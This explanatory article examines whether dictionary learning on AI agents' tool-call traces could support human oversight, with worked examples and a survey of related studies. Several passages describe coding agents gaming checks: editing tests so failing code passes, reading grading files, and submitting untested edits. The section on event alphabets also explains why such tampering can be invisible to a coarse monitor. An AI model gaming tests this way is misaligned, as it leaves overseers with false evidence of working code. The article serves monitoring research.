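# Dictionary learning on agent behavior traces as a form of interpretability

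## What would a dictionary of agent behavior be?

Dictionary learning on agent behavior traces might make the behavior of AI agents easier for people to follow. An AI agent here means a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, together with the software around it. Each run leaves a trace, the ordered record of what the agent did. Dictionary learning is a statistical technique that finds a set of recurring patterns in a body of data, so that combining a few of them approximates any one piece of the data. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do, apply it mostly to the numbers inside a model. Applied to traces instead, it might find patterns of action that an overseer can name, count and search for. Hardly anyone has tried this, so whether it would work is largely an open question.

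### A trace, event by event

The trace below is made up, but its commands come from *SWE-agent* (2024), an early system in which a language model repairs bugs in software projects. In it, a user has reported that a date-parsing function crashes on an empty string.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `create` | reproduce.py | new empty file |
| 2 | `edit` | add a call to parse_date with an empty string | file updated |
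| 3 | `python` | reproduce.py | crash: index error |
| 4 | `search_dir` | parse_date | one match, in dates.py |
| 5 | `open` | dates.py | text of the file |
| 6 | `edit` | return nothing if the string is empty | file updated |
| 7 | `python` | reproduce.py | no crash |
| 8 | `rm` | reproduce.py | file deleted |
| 9 | `submit` | none | patch handed in |

Each row is an event, meaning one recorded step. Each event here is a tool call, in which the model generates the name of an outside program and its arguments, and the surrounding software runs the program and returns the result. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking traces against rules, stores a call as exactly three fields: name, arguments and result. The glossary in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent from a chat window by the closed loop, in which the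 result of one call re-enters the model's context before the next call. Real traces often also contain the text the model wrote between calls.

The surrounding software is called the scaffold (also "harness" or "framework"). *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) defines scaffolds as the wrappers that determine which tools a model can use, how it acquires context and how it reacts to feedback. Scaffolds strongly affect the trace, so actions with the same purpose can produce quite different raw events. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analyzed 143,209 traces of coding agents and found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 92.4% of its recognized edits with a built-in editing tool when it ran inside the Claude Code scaffold, but only 37.0% under a more generic one, where it often rewrote files through shell commands instead.

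To compare such traces, researchers therefore first map raw events to a smaller set of categories, the event alphabet. Badertdinov and Golubev wrote rules that sort calls into ten primary operations, including search, file reading, file mutation and formal testing. On a sample of 500 events, their rules matched the consensus of six language models 82.4% of the time, so the mapping introduces some error before any learning begins. It also deliberately discards information. If the alphabet has one symbol for "edit", a dictionary learned from it cannot distinguish an edit to a test from an edit to the program under test.

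### From a trace to a sparse code

In symbols, dictionary learning looks for

x ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero.

Here x is one piece of data written as a list of numbers. D is the dictionary, a table whose columns are the patterns, or atoms. The list z holds one weight per atom and is the sparse code of x.

If the alphabet is the seven commands in the example, x counts how often each occurs, which is twice for `edit` and `python` and once for each of the other five. Suppose the dictionary has 203 atoms, including one for reproducing a bug (`create`, `edit`, `python`), one for finding code (`search_dir`, `open`), and one for fixing, checking and submitting (`edit`, `python`, `rm`, `submit`). These three add up to x exactly, so z has a 1 for each of them and a 0 for each of the other 200. If the agent had written two reproduction scripts, z would have a 2 for the first atom.

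The example is simplified in two ways. Its atoms are hand-picked, whereas a learning algorithm receives only a large number of x's and has to find both D and z, trading reconstruction error against the number of atoms in use. Counts also discard the order of events, which matters a lot in behavior, and keeping it requires a richer x. But the example does show why sparsity is needed. A dictionary with one atom per command would reconstruct every trace perfectly, but we would learn nothing from it. It would also need seven nonzero weights here instead of three, so the demand for sparsity pushes the algorithm toward atoms that combine commands. The example also shows how a sparse code differs from a clustering, which would give the whole run a single label.

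A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that does this job in one pass. Its encoder computes z from x, and its decoder multiplies z by D to rebuild x. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three SAEs that Anthropic researchers trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. The largest dictionary had about 34 million atoms. Fewer than 300 were active on average for each token (a word or piece of a word), and these active atoms together accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the data. One atom responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to writing about neuroscience.

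The data in that case were activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at a given layer for each token. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that activations are dense, meaning that nearly every coordinate is nonzero at nearly every step, and that no single coordinate has a meaning a person could name. The usual account is that networks represent concepts as directions in this space, and fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. If that is right, the activations contain meaningful directions that individual coordinates don't reveal, and an SAE is a tool for separating them.

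The argument that made SAEs popular for activations does not carry over to traces. The coordinates of the x above already have names, and nothing suggests that an agent's log is a compressed mixture of hidden concepts. SAEs do not strictly need such a mixture. *Position* (2025), a paper in favor of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, describes early ones that took images directly as input and learned features such as edges. But the case for using SAEs on behavior has to rest on people's need for units of a size that the log does not supply.

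### Between the call and the run

Agents such as Claude Code and Codex now work for hours or even days (Gao, Sun et al., 2026, *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*). Their traces are long, messy text that nobody designed for human readers, and there are very many of them. In the comparisons that Badertdinov and Golubev report in detail, agents averaged between about 13 and 54 calls per run. At that rate, the researchers' whole corpus would contain millions of calls.

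Reading every call is impractical at that scale, and a single call is often ambiguous. In the example, the `edit` at step 2 builds a throwaway script, while the `edit` at step 6 makes the repair. Whether the whole run succeeded is too coarse a measure, because agents with nearly equal solve rates can behave differently. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that shared a scaffold and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other. All 60 pairs differed measurably on at least two of six workflow measures, such as the number of actions or the share spent on exploration. When the researchers split a single agent's runs in half and compared the halves, they found a difference that broad only 6.4% of the time. But five of the six measures are totals or shares over a run, so they give little information about when an agent stopped testing or what it had just seen when it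 did.

The interesting units seem to lie in between. SWE-agent's developers found some in 2024 when they listed the most common three-call patterns in successful runs. 156 of those runs began with `create`, `edit`, `python`, which the developers labeled "Reproduction" by hand. Runs also often ended with `edit`, `python`, `rm`, `submit`. Ideally, a learned dictionary would find such patterns by itself, including ones no developer thought to look for.

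Interest in this middle level grew enough in 2026 to support workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. COLM (2026), the Conference on Language Modeling, scheduled its first Workshop on Agent Behavior for October 9 in San Francisco and invited work on how agents achieve their results. According to the call for NeurIPS's *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)*, people read execution logs largely for outcomes, and there is a "missing layer between raw behavioral data and meaningful human oversight".

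### Three inputs, and who holds them

So far x has stood for recorded actions. An atom learned from those actions alone, without access to the agent's activations, is a behavior feature. Researchers studying agents can also feed an SAE two other kinds of data. Published work easily mixes up the three, because each procedure produces a list of features with short English labels.

One alternative is to give the trace, as text, to a separate language model (the reader) and decompose the reader's activations. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with traces of agents learning to play the board game Diplomacy, and *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does it to compare the answers of different chatbots. Because the reader has been trained on language, its activations can capture tone, topic or role-play, which an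 event alphabet would lose. However, the resulting features depend on the reader as well as the agent.

The other alternative is to decompose the activations of the agent's own model. Only these activation features come from the system that chose the actions, which is a large advantage in principle but does not guarantee that the features are useful. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) examines a web agent that sometimes tries to use page elements that do not exist. The study applied an SAE with 131,072 features, pretrained on text, to the agent's model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and looked for the features whose activity differed most between valid and hallucinated choices. The top ten mostly promoted words unrelated to the failure. The study covers one model at one layer, and an SAE trained on agent data might do better, but the result suggests that features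 learned from ordinary text may not fit what agents do.

Suppose each of the three procedures produced a feature labeled "reruns a failing test without changing anything". The label would describe something different in each case, so each description would need its own evidence. If the dictionary was learned from recorded actions, the label would describe a pattern in the log. If it was learned from the activations of another model reading the log, the label would describe how that model processes the log. If it was learned from the agent's own activations, the label might describe part of the computation that produced the action.

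Activations are also harder to obtain than behavior traces. Recording an agent's activations requires running its model, so researchers must be its developer, have the developer's permission, or study a model with public weights. Templeton and colleagues could study the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet because they worked for the company that made it. A business that rents a model over the internet, or an auditor hired by that business, usually can't get activations. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) therefore assumes no access to parameters, hidden states or token probabilities. It uses emitted text, executed actions and feedback from the environment to compute 31 simple counts, rates and indicators, such as repeated actions and loops. Anyone with access to that data could also run a reader model.

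Sometimes an overseer has less than that, and a dictionary can only contain patterns in what was logged. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for logging calls to AI models, makes message content and tool definitions opt-in, and warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. A log that follows the defaults can record which model ran and how many tokens it used, but omit what the model wrote. Even a full trace has gaps. The `python` call at step 3 is a single event, whatever files the script opened. *AgentSpy* (2026) therefore records system calls and network traffic as well. Among runs that passed all their tests, this wider record showed that 7% had read the grading files.

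### The direct literature as of December 2026

Literature searches in December 2026 found no published work that trains an SAE only on agents' action sequences and then tests its features for oversight. Companies may have unpublished work of this kind. Most related published work either doesn't use a sparse dictionary or doesn't study agents.

The closest existing tool to such a dictionary is ProcGrep, the software library that Oderinwale's paper introduces. It learns a vocabulary from coding-agent traces by byte-pair encoding, a compression method that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols into a new one. In the date-parsing example, `edit` followed by `python` is the only pair that occurs twice, so it would merge first. The resulting chunks are roughly the desired size, but they are not sparse codes. Each event falls into exactly one chunk, and a chunk cannot skip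 over an interruption, whereas the atoms in a sparse code can overlap and carry weights. *CIPO* (2026) merges tool calls in much the same way, but to train agents with larger composite tools, not to observe them.

Other projects learn the phases or states of a run. *AutoSpec* (2026) reduces the calls of eight agents to five symbols and fits a hidden Markov model that assigns each call to one of five phases. One phase, mostly reading, accounts for 16% of Claude Opus 5.5's calls and 53% of GLM 5.3's. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reconstructs finite state machines from alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols and uses them to predict failures. In *ATLAS* (2026), a language model creates the alphabet, and an algorithm then learns the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. These models capture order well, but they don't describe one stretch of behavior as several patterns at once.

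People have also built vocabularies without such learning. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) provides a small codebook for retail agents that links every label to its source events. Gao and colleagues derived 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories from 565 descriptions of agents in published papers. Their human annotators agreed well on the 10 actions (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the 120 categories (0.27). This is perhaps the best argument for learned units, since an algorithm applies its atoms consistently, although the people who name 200 atoms may well disagree just as much. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) use language models to build codebooks, and the models recovered 73–91% of the failure types in human-made taxonomies. *Hodoscope* (2026) directs reviewers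 to actions that are unusually common in one group of agents compared with others, without using a fixed vocabulary of misbehavior.

Researchers have applied sparse or nearly sparse learning to event records outside the study of agents. The closest example is *From Packets to Patterns* (2026), which applies an SAE with 512 features to records of people's network traffic. Another network first condenses the traffic into 64 numbers, however, so the SAE's input is a learned representation rather than the events themselves. *Learning Representations of Event Time Series with Sparse Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection* (2025) starts from the events, but uses the penalty on z mainly to get a compact summary rather than a large dictionary. *Analyzing Business Process Anomalies Using Autoencoders* (2018) fed office event logs to autoencoders with a narrow middle layer, whereas an SAE's would be wide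 and mostly inactive. These cases make it plausible that the technique would run on agent traces, but they are not evidence that people could interpret its atoms.

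## How are sparse features learned from a sequence of actions?

Little work has been done on this directly, so a procedure for learning behavior features has to combine methods from neighboring fields. The five steps are to map raw events to an event alphabet, cut traces into windows, turn each window into a list of numbers, fit a dictionary to those lists, and name the atoms. Researchers have done versions of the first three steps on the traces of coding agents. The methods for fitting and naming come mostly from work on brain recordings and language models. It is uncertain whether they would give useful results on traces, but a small example can show what they would do.

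### From events to numbers

Suppose the alphabet has five symbols: S for searching, R for reading a file, E for editing, T for running tests and U for submitting. Published alphabets are often about this small. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, sorted the actions of 126 agent configurations into six categories. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, sorted those of three agents into eight, and set aside the 8.3% of actions that fit none of them. With the five symbols, a run in which an agent searches, reads twice, alternates edits with tests and then submits becomes

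S R R E T E T E U.

Counting adjacent pairs instead of single symbols keeps some of the order. This trace contains SR, RR, RE and EU once each, and ET and TE twice each. Five symbols allow 25 different pairs, so x is a list of 25 counts, and 19 of them are zero for this trace.

Ma and colleagues count pairs of more detailed labels. Each label combines a step's category, whether the previous step produced an error, and whether the step falls in the early, middle or late third of the run. That gives 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 labels and up to 1,296 distinct pairs, of which a few dozen occur in a typical trace. They use the pairs to compute summary statistics, such as how often an agent repeats a pair, but the counts could also be the input to a dictionary.

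Pair counts still omit a lot of information about order. The traces S R E R T R U and S R T R E R U contain the same six pairs, so a method that uses only pair counts can't distinguish them. But in the first, the agent tests its edit before submitting, while in the second, it edits after its only test and submits the edit untested.

A long run also mixes many behaviors, so it is cut into windows. Bouzenia and Pradel looked for frequent sequences of a fixed length and found that four to six actions worked best, because shorter sequences were trivial and longer ones were too varied to recur. They chose four. Overlapping windows give less weight to the beginning and end of a run. The nine-event trace, for example, yields six windows of four events, and the edit at step 6 appears in four of them while the submission appears in only one. This matters for oversight because the end is where an agent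 decides that its work is done. Padding each trace with blank steps would correct the imbalance.

### What the algorithm minimizes

Given many such lists, the usual objective is to choose the dictionary D and the codes z that make

‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

as small as possible, summed over all the windows. The first term takes the difference between each count and its reconstruction, squares it and adds up the results. The second adds up the sizes of the weights in z and multiplies the sum by λ, a number that the researcher sets. A larger λ makes each active atom more expensive, so the codes become sparser and the reconstruction worse.

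Suppose the whole nine-event trace is one window and the dictionary contains three atoms: "survey" (SR and RR), "test loop" (ET and TE) and "submit after an untested edit" (EU). The best code then gives these atoms coefficients of 1, 2 and 1, respectively.

| Pair | Count in trace | Survey × 1 | Test loop × 2 | Untested submit × 1 | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
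| RR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RE | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ET | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| TE | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| EU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only RE, the step from reading to editing, remains unexplained. The squared error is 1, compared with a sum of squared counts of 12. So three numbers describe the run quite well, and a person can read them as one survey, two test loops, and one untested edit at the end.

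I chose these atoms to suit one trace, and they do badly on a shorter one, S R E T U. It contains SR without RR and ET without TE, so the best weights for the survey and the test loop are one half each, and the squared error is 3 out of 4.

 A learning algorithm has to find atoms that suit thousands of traces at once.

The penalty can also remove rare atoms that matter to people. Researchers scale every atom to length 1 so that the algorithm can't reduce the penalty by using huge atoms and tiny weights. The weights for the nine-event trace then become 1.41, 2.83 and 1. With λ = 1, the penalty lowers each weight by 0.5. With λ = 2, it lowers each by 1, which removes "submit after an untested edit" from the code. An overseer would probably want to keep that atom most, but it occurs once and covers one pair, so dropping it adds little reconstruction error. The objective favors atoms that account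 for more of the record, regardless of their importance to people.

### Three ways to solve it

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) requires every number in the atoms and the codes to be zero or more. This suits counts well. Without the restriction, an algorithm could describe a short run as a long repair minus a test loop, which may add up correctly but is hard to interpret as something an agent did. *Unsupervised discovery of temporal sequences in high-dimensional datasets, with applications to neuroscience* (Mackevicius, Bahle and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure, which alternates between adjusting the atoms and adjusting the codes to reduce the squared error. The procedure can get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so the paper recommends running it several times. Plain NMF does not guarantee sparse codes, so one would normally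 add the sparsity penalty.

K-SVD also alternates between two steps, but it directly limits each sample to at most k active atoms. The Stanford AI Lab describes it as a generalization of k-means clustering in which each sample can belong to several clusters. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) explain in *DB-KSVD* that finding the best k atoms for a sample is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so they use a greedy shortcut called matching pursuit. Matching pursuit picks the atom that best matches the data, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on what remains. On the nine-event trace, it would pick the test loop, then the survey, then the untested submission. With k = 2, it would stop after the survey.

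The other step of K-SVD improves the atoms one at a time. For each atom, the algorithm collects the samples that use it, removes what all the other atoms explain, and replaces the atom with the single pattern that best fits the remainder. If the nine-event trace were the only one using "survey", the remainder would be one each of SR, RR and RE. The new atom would contain all three, and the error would fall to zero. The atom would also need a new name, perhaps "survey, then start editing". With thousands of traces, RE would enter the atom only to the extent that it tends to occur with SR and RR.

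A top-k SAE replaces the greedy search with a neural network. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one trained on the activations of GPT-4. The encoder subtracts a learned offset from x, multiplies the result by a table of weights to get one score per atom, keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder rebuilds x as in other SAEs and adds the offset back. Because k fixes the number of active atoms, training minimizes the squared error alone, without a penalty that would also shrink the scores of the atoms that stay.

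The encoder is fast because it scores all the atoms at once, but this means it can select atoms that match the same actions. Suppose the dictionary also had an atom for ET alone, and the encoder scored each atom simply by its match with x. With k = 3, it would keep the test loop (2.83), ET (2) and the survey (1.41), and miss the untested submission (1). Matching pursuit would avoid this, because no ET remains to match once it has subtracted the test loops. An encoder has to learn to compensate during training, which it can do in this case by subtracting the count of TE from that of ET. Some of an SAE's atoms may also never activate. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that this happened to up to 90% of atoms without countermeasures, which reduced the share to 7% in their largest SAE, with 16 million atoms.

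I see no strong reason to prefer an SAE for pair counts. SAEs became standard for activations for two reasons, which the Stanford post quotes from the researchers who introduced them there. SAEs scale easily to very large datasets, and older methods might be "too strong", finding features in the activations that the model itself cannot access. Neither reason has much force for traces. Valentin and colleagues sped up K-SVD enough to handle millions of samples with thousands of dimensions, and it was competitive with SAEs on six standard measures. Model access doesn't matter either, because the features of a log are used by people, not by a network.

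NMF or K-SVD would be a reasonable place to start, and an SAE would be worth using if x became much larger or came from another network.

Whatever the method, low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary has found interesting structure. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active atom could reconstruct its data perfectly by storing one atom for every case, and still have no interesting structure. That limit is remote for activations but can be very close for traces. Five symbols allow only 625 different windows of four events, so a dictionary with 625 atoms could memorize all of them.

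### Order and gaps

NMF, K-SVD and SAEs all treat x as an unordered list, so they know only as much about time as the researcher puts into it. Convolutional dictionaries store order in the atoms instead. In the notation of Mackevicius and colleagues, who used them to find sequences in the activity of neurons,

X(n, t) ≈ Σₖ Σ_ℓ W(n, k, ℓ) · H(k, t − ℓ).

For a trace, X would be a table with a row for each symbol n and a column for each step t, with a 1 wherever symbol n occurs at step t. Each atom k is a smaller table W that gives the strength of each symbol ℓ steps after the atom begins. H records when each atom begins and how strongly, so a sparse H has few starting points.

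This method represents the nine-event trace as "search, read, read" starting at step 1, "edit, test" starting at steps 4 and 6, and "edit, submit" starting at step 8. Four nonzero weights reconstruct every event, including the transition that the pair counts did not account for, and an overseer can use their positions to decide where in the run to look. Window boundaries also matter less, because an atom can begin at any step.

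An atom can also have a gap. If it contains E at the start, T two steps later and nothing in between, it matches an edit followed by a test with any one event between them, and another atom can account for that event. But the gap has a fixed length. If an agent reads one file between editing and testing, and three files the next time, representing both sequences takes two atoms, or one blurred atom that spreads T over several positions. Methods such as PrefixSpan, which Oderinwale also tried on agent traces, find ordered patterns with gaps of any length, but they list frequent patterns and do not reconstruct the trace as a weighted sum of them.

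Convolutional atoms bring problems of their own. Mackevicius and colleagues found that when the dictionary has more atoms than the data has sequences, two atoms may share the same occurrence of a sequence, or each cover half of it, or take turns covering different occurrences. Different random starting points then give different atoms. Their remedy is an extra penalty that makes atoms compete for the same stretch of data. With it, the method recovered three planted sequences from noiseless simulated recordings. *Sparse convolutional coding for neuronal ensemble identification* (2016) reports a related trouble, in which parts of a pattern go missing after one round of fitting, and deals with it by lengthening and re-centering the patterns. On agent traces, these faults could give an overseer three entries for one habit, or one entry for half of it. (Non-uniqueness affects dictionaries learned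 from activations as well.)

### Merging neighbors and switching states

Byte-pair encoding, the method behind Oderinwale's ProcGrep, handles order differently. Take the two traces S R R E T E T E U and S R E T U, with 14 symbols in total. The most frequent adjacent pair is ET, which occurs three times, so it becomes a new symbol:

S R R [ET] [ET] E U and S R [ET] U.

That leaves 11 symbols. The next merge is a tie between SR and R[ET], which both occur twice. Either merge shortens the total to nine, but SR attaches reading to the search before it, while R[ET] attaches it to the edit after it. Chunks cannot share an event, so byte-pair encoding can make only one of these merges where they overlap, and early merges constrain all the later ones. No information is lost, because the chunks always spell out the original trace. The method is also simple and gives the same result every time if it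 breaks ties by a fixed rule.

A hidden Markov model assumes that the agent is in one unobserved state at each step. Each state has its own probabilities for which symbol it produces and which state comes next. If the model were fitted to the nine-event trace and many like it, its states might resemble surveying, testing and finishing. The edit at step 8 would be hard to assign to one state, because it follows a test, as in the test loop, and also leads directly to submission. The pair-count code uses this edit in both atoms. The hidden Markov model can give testing a probability of 60% and finishing 40%, but these probabilities express uncertainty about which single state the agent is in, not that both descriptions are true.

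The difference grows with the number of behaviors that can overlap. If ten behaviors can each occur independently, a dictionary needs ten atoms, while a model with one state at a time needs up to 1,024 states to represent every combination. *Point process models for sequence detection in high-dimensional neural spike trains* (2020) describes a similar advantage of convolutional NMF over clustering, which is that it can capture sequences that share some of their neurons. But unlike a dictionary, a hidden Markov model has a built-in way to calculate how likely the next event is, so it can flag a surprising one.

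Some neural methods also allow only one label at a time. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) studied agents in simple games and a simulated running task. Its network encodes a sequence of situations and actions, then replaces each encoded step with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. In effect, each step gets a sparse code with a single 1. Small changes in the input could give similar behaviors different entries, so the researchers added a clustering stage to group related entries.

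### Naming the atoms

Atoms learned from pair counts should be easier to name than atoms learned from activations, because each is a list of named pairs, such as ET and TE. To name an atom that an SAE has learned from a less readable x, one looks at the windows in which the atom is most active and describes what they share.

A feature's name can be too broad or too narrow. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues discuss a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" covers these cases, but also many in which the feature does not activate. To get more exact descriptions, they tested an automatic method. It starts with a sequence that activates a feature, finds the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which positions it can replace with a wildcard. It then scores the description by how often it matches when the feature is inactive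 and how often it fails to match when the feature is active. The method should transfer easily to traces, because the sequences are short and use few symbols.

In the worked example, the name "submit after an untested edit" is accurate whenever EU occurs, but some runs that fit the name do not contain EU. For example, an agent that edits, rereads the file and submits produces the sequence E R U. The name also doesn't explain why the agent skipped testing. Gao and colleagues, whose taxonomy covers the text agents write as well as their actions, examined a run in which the agent wrote that testing would be prudent, noted that it could not run a server, and submitted anyway. Agents recognized such a limit and then submitted in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones, which is suggestive at best. An atom learned from actions alone could not distinguish these runs from ones in which the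 agent never considered testing.

### What the alphabet settles in advance

The most consequential choice, which actions share a symbol, comes before any learning. In the date-parsing example, two agents could both leave the trace S R E T U. One edits dates.py so that the function handles an empty string, while the other edits the test file so that the test expects a crash. Both then run the tests, which pass, and submit. If E stands for any edit, both traces contain SR, RE, ET and TU once each, so they have the same x. Since the sparse code depends only on x, every dictionary gives the honest repair and the tampered test the same code, regardless of the dictionary's size or how much data it was learned from.

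*The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists such tampering among the ways coding agents game their rewards, and defines it as changing whatever is used to judge correctness, including tests, assertions and expected outputs. In one of its cases, an agent working on a bug in Django, a popular web framework, modified the tests even though it had been told it did not have to.

Recording the arguments of each call would help in this example, because they contain the name of the edited file. Splitting E into edits to source files and edits to test files then gives the two runs different codes. Recording results would not help here, because the tests pass in both runs. Good programmers often add tests, so it would be better to separate new test files from existing ones as well. Results then become useful, because a failing test followed by an edit to that existing test and then a pass is much more suspicious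 than any of the three events alone. A person would still need to review the sequence, since the old test may have been wrong.

Published alphabets differ a lot on this point. Ma and colleagues put all edits in one category and group submission with commands such as `git` and `pip`, so their alphabet cannot express tampering or "submit after an untested edit". Bouzenia and Pradel separate writing a test that reproduces a bug from writing a fix, but weakening an existing test fits neither category. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which agents write game-playing programs, comes closest, with labels that separate test code from the main program and new files from ones that existed before the run. A language model assigns these labels.

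*What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) records three things for each event: one of nine action types, its target (such as a file path or a search query) and a label for its effect. A file edit "survived" if it lasted to the end of the run and was "reverted" if a later edit overwrote it. The honest and the tampered edit would both count as surviving, so the target again separates them. These effect labels also require the complete run, so they suit later review better than a monitor that has to react while the agent works.

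Extracting arguments can be difficult. Badertdinov and Golubev found that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in a generic scaffold, made 72.1% of its recognized edits through short Python scripts. An alphabet based on tool names would record those edits as running a script. Badertdinov and Golubev's parser reads the commands and uses file paths to tell tests from other files, though this distinction is one of its less reliable labels. Checking paths may also miss some of what *The Verification Horizon* counts as tampering, such as a change to a stored expected output outside the test folder.

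Every distinction also makes the symbols rarer. Splitting edits by source or test file and by new or existing file, and test runs by pass or fail, turns five symbols into nine. That raises the number of possible pairs from 25 to 81 and the number of possible three-step sequences from 125 to 729. Most of these will hardly ever occur, and an atom for a rare sequence reduces the total error so little that the algorithm may never create it. People run into a similar limit. With 46 labels, Gao and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of only 0.44, and the researchers merged or removed rare labels while building their taxonomy.

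Counting attributes separately, with one number for edits, one for test files and so on, avoids the multiplication but loses the link between an edit and the file it changed. A run that reads a test and edits the source would have the same counts as a run that reads the source and edits a test, so the two would again be indistinguishable.

Valentin and colleagues review a condition that guarantees recovery of the right atoms when few are active and no two overlap much. With 25 pair counts and a dictionary of 50 atoms, the guarantee holds for at most three active atoms per window. With 1,296 pair counts and 2,592 atoms, it holds for up to 25. So a richer alphabet makes overlapping behaviors easier to separate, at least in the best case. But a larger dictionary also needs more data. In the model they cite, the minimum number of samples grows with the square of the number of atoms. That model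 assumes that weights and noise follow a bell curve, which surely isn't true of tool calls, so the exact numbers are only a rough guide.

For detecting tampering, a simple rule that flags any run in which an agent changes an existing test between a failure and a pass may work better than a dictionary. Learned atoms are appealing because they might reveal patterns for which nobody has written a rule, but they can do this only if the alphabet already contains the relevant distinction. Someone has to choose that alphabet before knowing which distinctions will matter.

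## What have vocabularies learned from tool calls shown so far?

Two studies have the most detailed results on learning units of behavior from agents' tool calls. Oderinwale's ProcGrep merges events that often occur next to each other into longer units, and *AutoSpec* fits a hidden Markov model. Neither produces a sparse dictionary, but both start from a set of event types and learn units longer than a single call and shorter than a whole run, so they are the closest evidence on what a dictionary might find. They mostly show that agents have recognizable habits, which a handful of hand-designed features can show just as well.

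### Ten agents and 192 units

Oderinwale applied ProcGrep to public traces of ten agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Seven ran in the SWE-agent scaffold, with models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 4. The other three were Claude 3.5 in Agentless, DeepSeek-V3 in Moatless and DeepSeek-R1 in DARS. Each agent had between 278 and 499 traces. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current agents.

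Byte-pair encoding needs a stopping point, because otherwise it keeps merging until the units are very long and rare. Oderinwale stopped at 192 units, where a score called the V-measure peaked at 0.644. It is

V = 2hc / (h + c),

where h (homogeneity) is high if each group contains only one kind of item, and c (completeness) is high if all items of one kind end up in the same group. It is unclear what the groups and items were. In the main text, Oderinwale defines the score over actions and the units that contain them, so 192 would be the vocabulary size at which units and actions correspond best. According to two figure captions, however, the score compares groups of traces with the agents that produced them, so 192 would be the size that best separates agents.

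If the captions are right, Oderinwale chose the vocabulary partly for how well it distinguishes agents, then tested it on the same criterion. This probably inflated the result only a little, since the score hardly changes between 128 and 256 units. But it would also mean the stopping rule doesn't favor units that correspond to meaningful steps.

A classifier that used the procedural patterns attributed unseen traces to the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when Oderinwale put all traces of the same task in either the training data or the test data, never both, so the classifier was apparently not just memorizing tasks.

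The 11.1% is one in nine, although the study has ten agents. One of the main results tables omits SWE-agent-LM-32B, a small model trained on Claude 3.7's traces, so the classifier probably covered the other nine. Oderinwale reports an F1 of only 0.20 to 0.30 for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the two agents that were easiest to confuse. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, and recall, the share of true cases found. If those scores come from the same nine-way test, overall accuracy could not exceed about 84%, even if the classifier made no mistakes on the other seven agents. It seems safest to treat 85.7% as a rough figure.

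Some of the agents are also very easy to recognize. Agentless always takes the same 13 steps, and the merges compress each of its runs into a single unit. The scaffold's developers scripted those steps, so recognizing the unit reveals nothing about Claude 3.5, the model that Agentless uses.

The most readable results in the study could be found by counting pairs of adjacent actions, without merged units. For each agent, Oderinwale lists the pair that sets it apart most. Moatless overuses the step from editing to submitting by a factor of 15.7. In Claude 4's traces, 60% of all transitions are from one file read directly to another.

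Claude 4's apparent failure to test its edits may come from the alphabet. Oderinwale checked the traces against a hand-written list of good practices and found that a test followed an edit within five steps in 0% of Claude 4's 288 runs. Yet Claude 4 solved 59% of its tasks, more than any other agent in the comparison, which would be strange if it almost never tested its work. Oderinwale notes that the newer Claude models do much of their work through the shell, so the alphabet more likely missed tests launched by shell commands. Badertdinov and Golubev, whose parser examines such commands, counted an average of 6.6 to 12.4 test runs by Claude Opus 5 on three example tasks. That is a later model, so their counts don't settle whether Claude 4 tested its edits. Still, an overseer should check what the alphabet counts as a test before concluding that an agent skips its tests.

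### Teachers, families and scaffolds

Oderinwale also measured how far apart the agents are, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p and q are the proportions in which two agents use each unit, and H is entropy in bits, the divergence is

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q).

The divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the agents share no units. For example, it is 0.31 between an agent that only edits and one that divides its actions equally between edits and tests.

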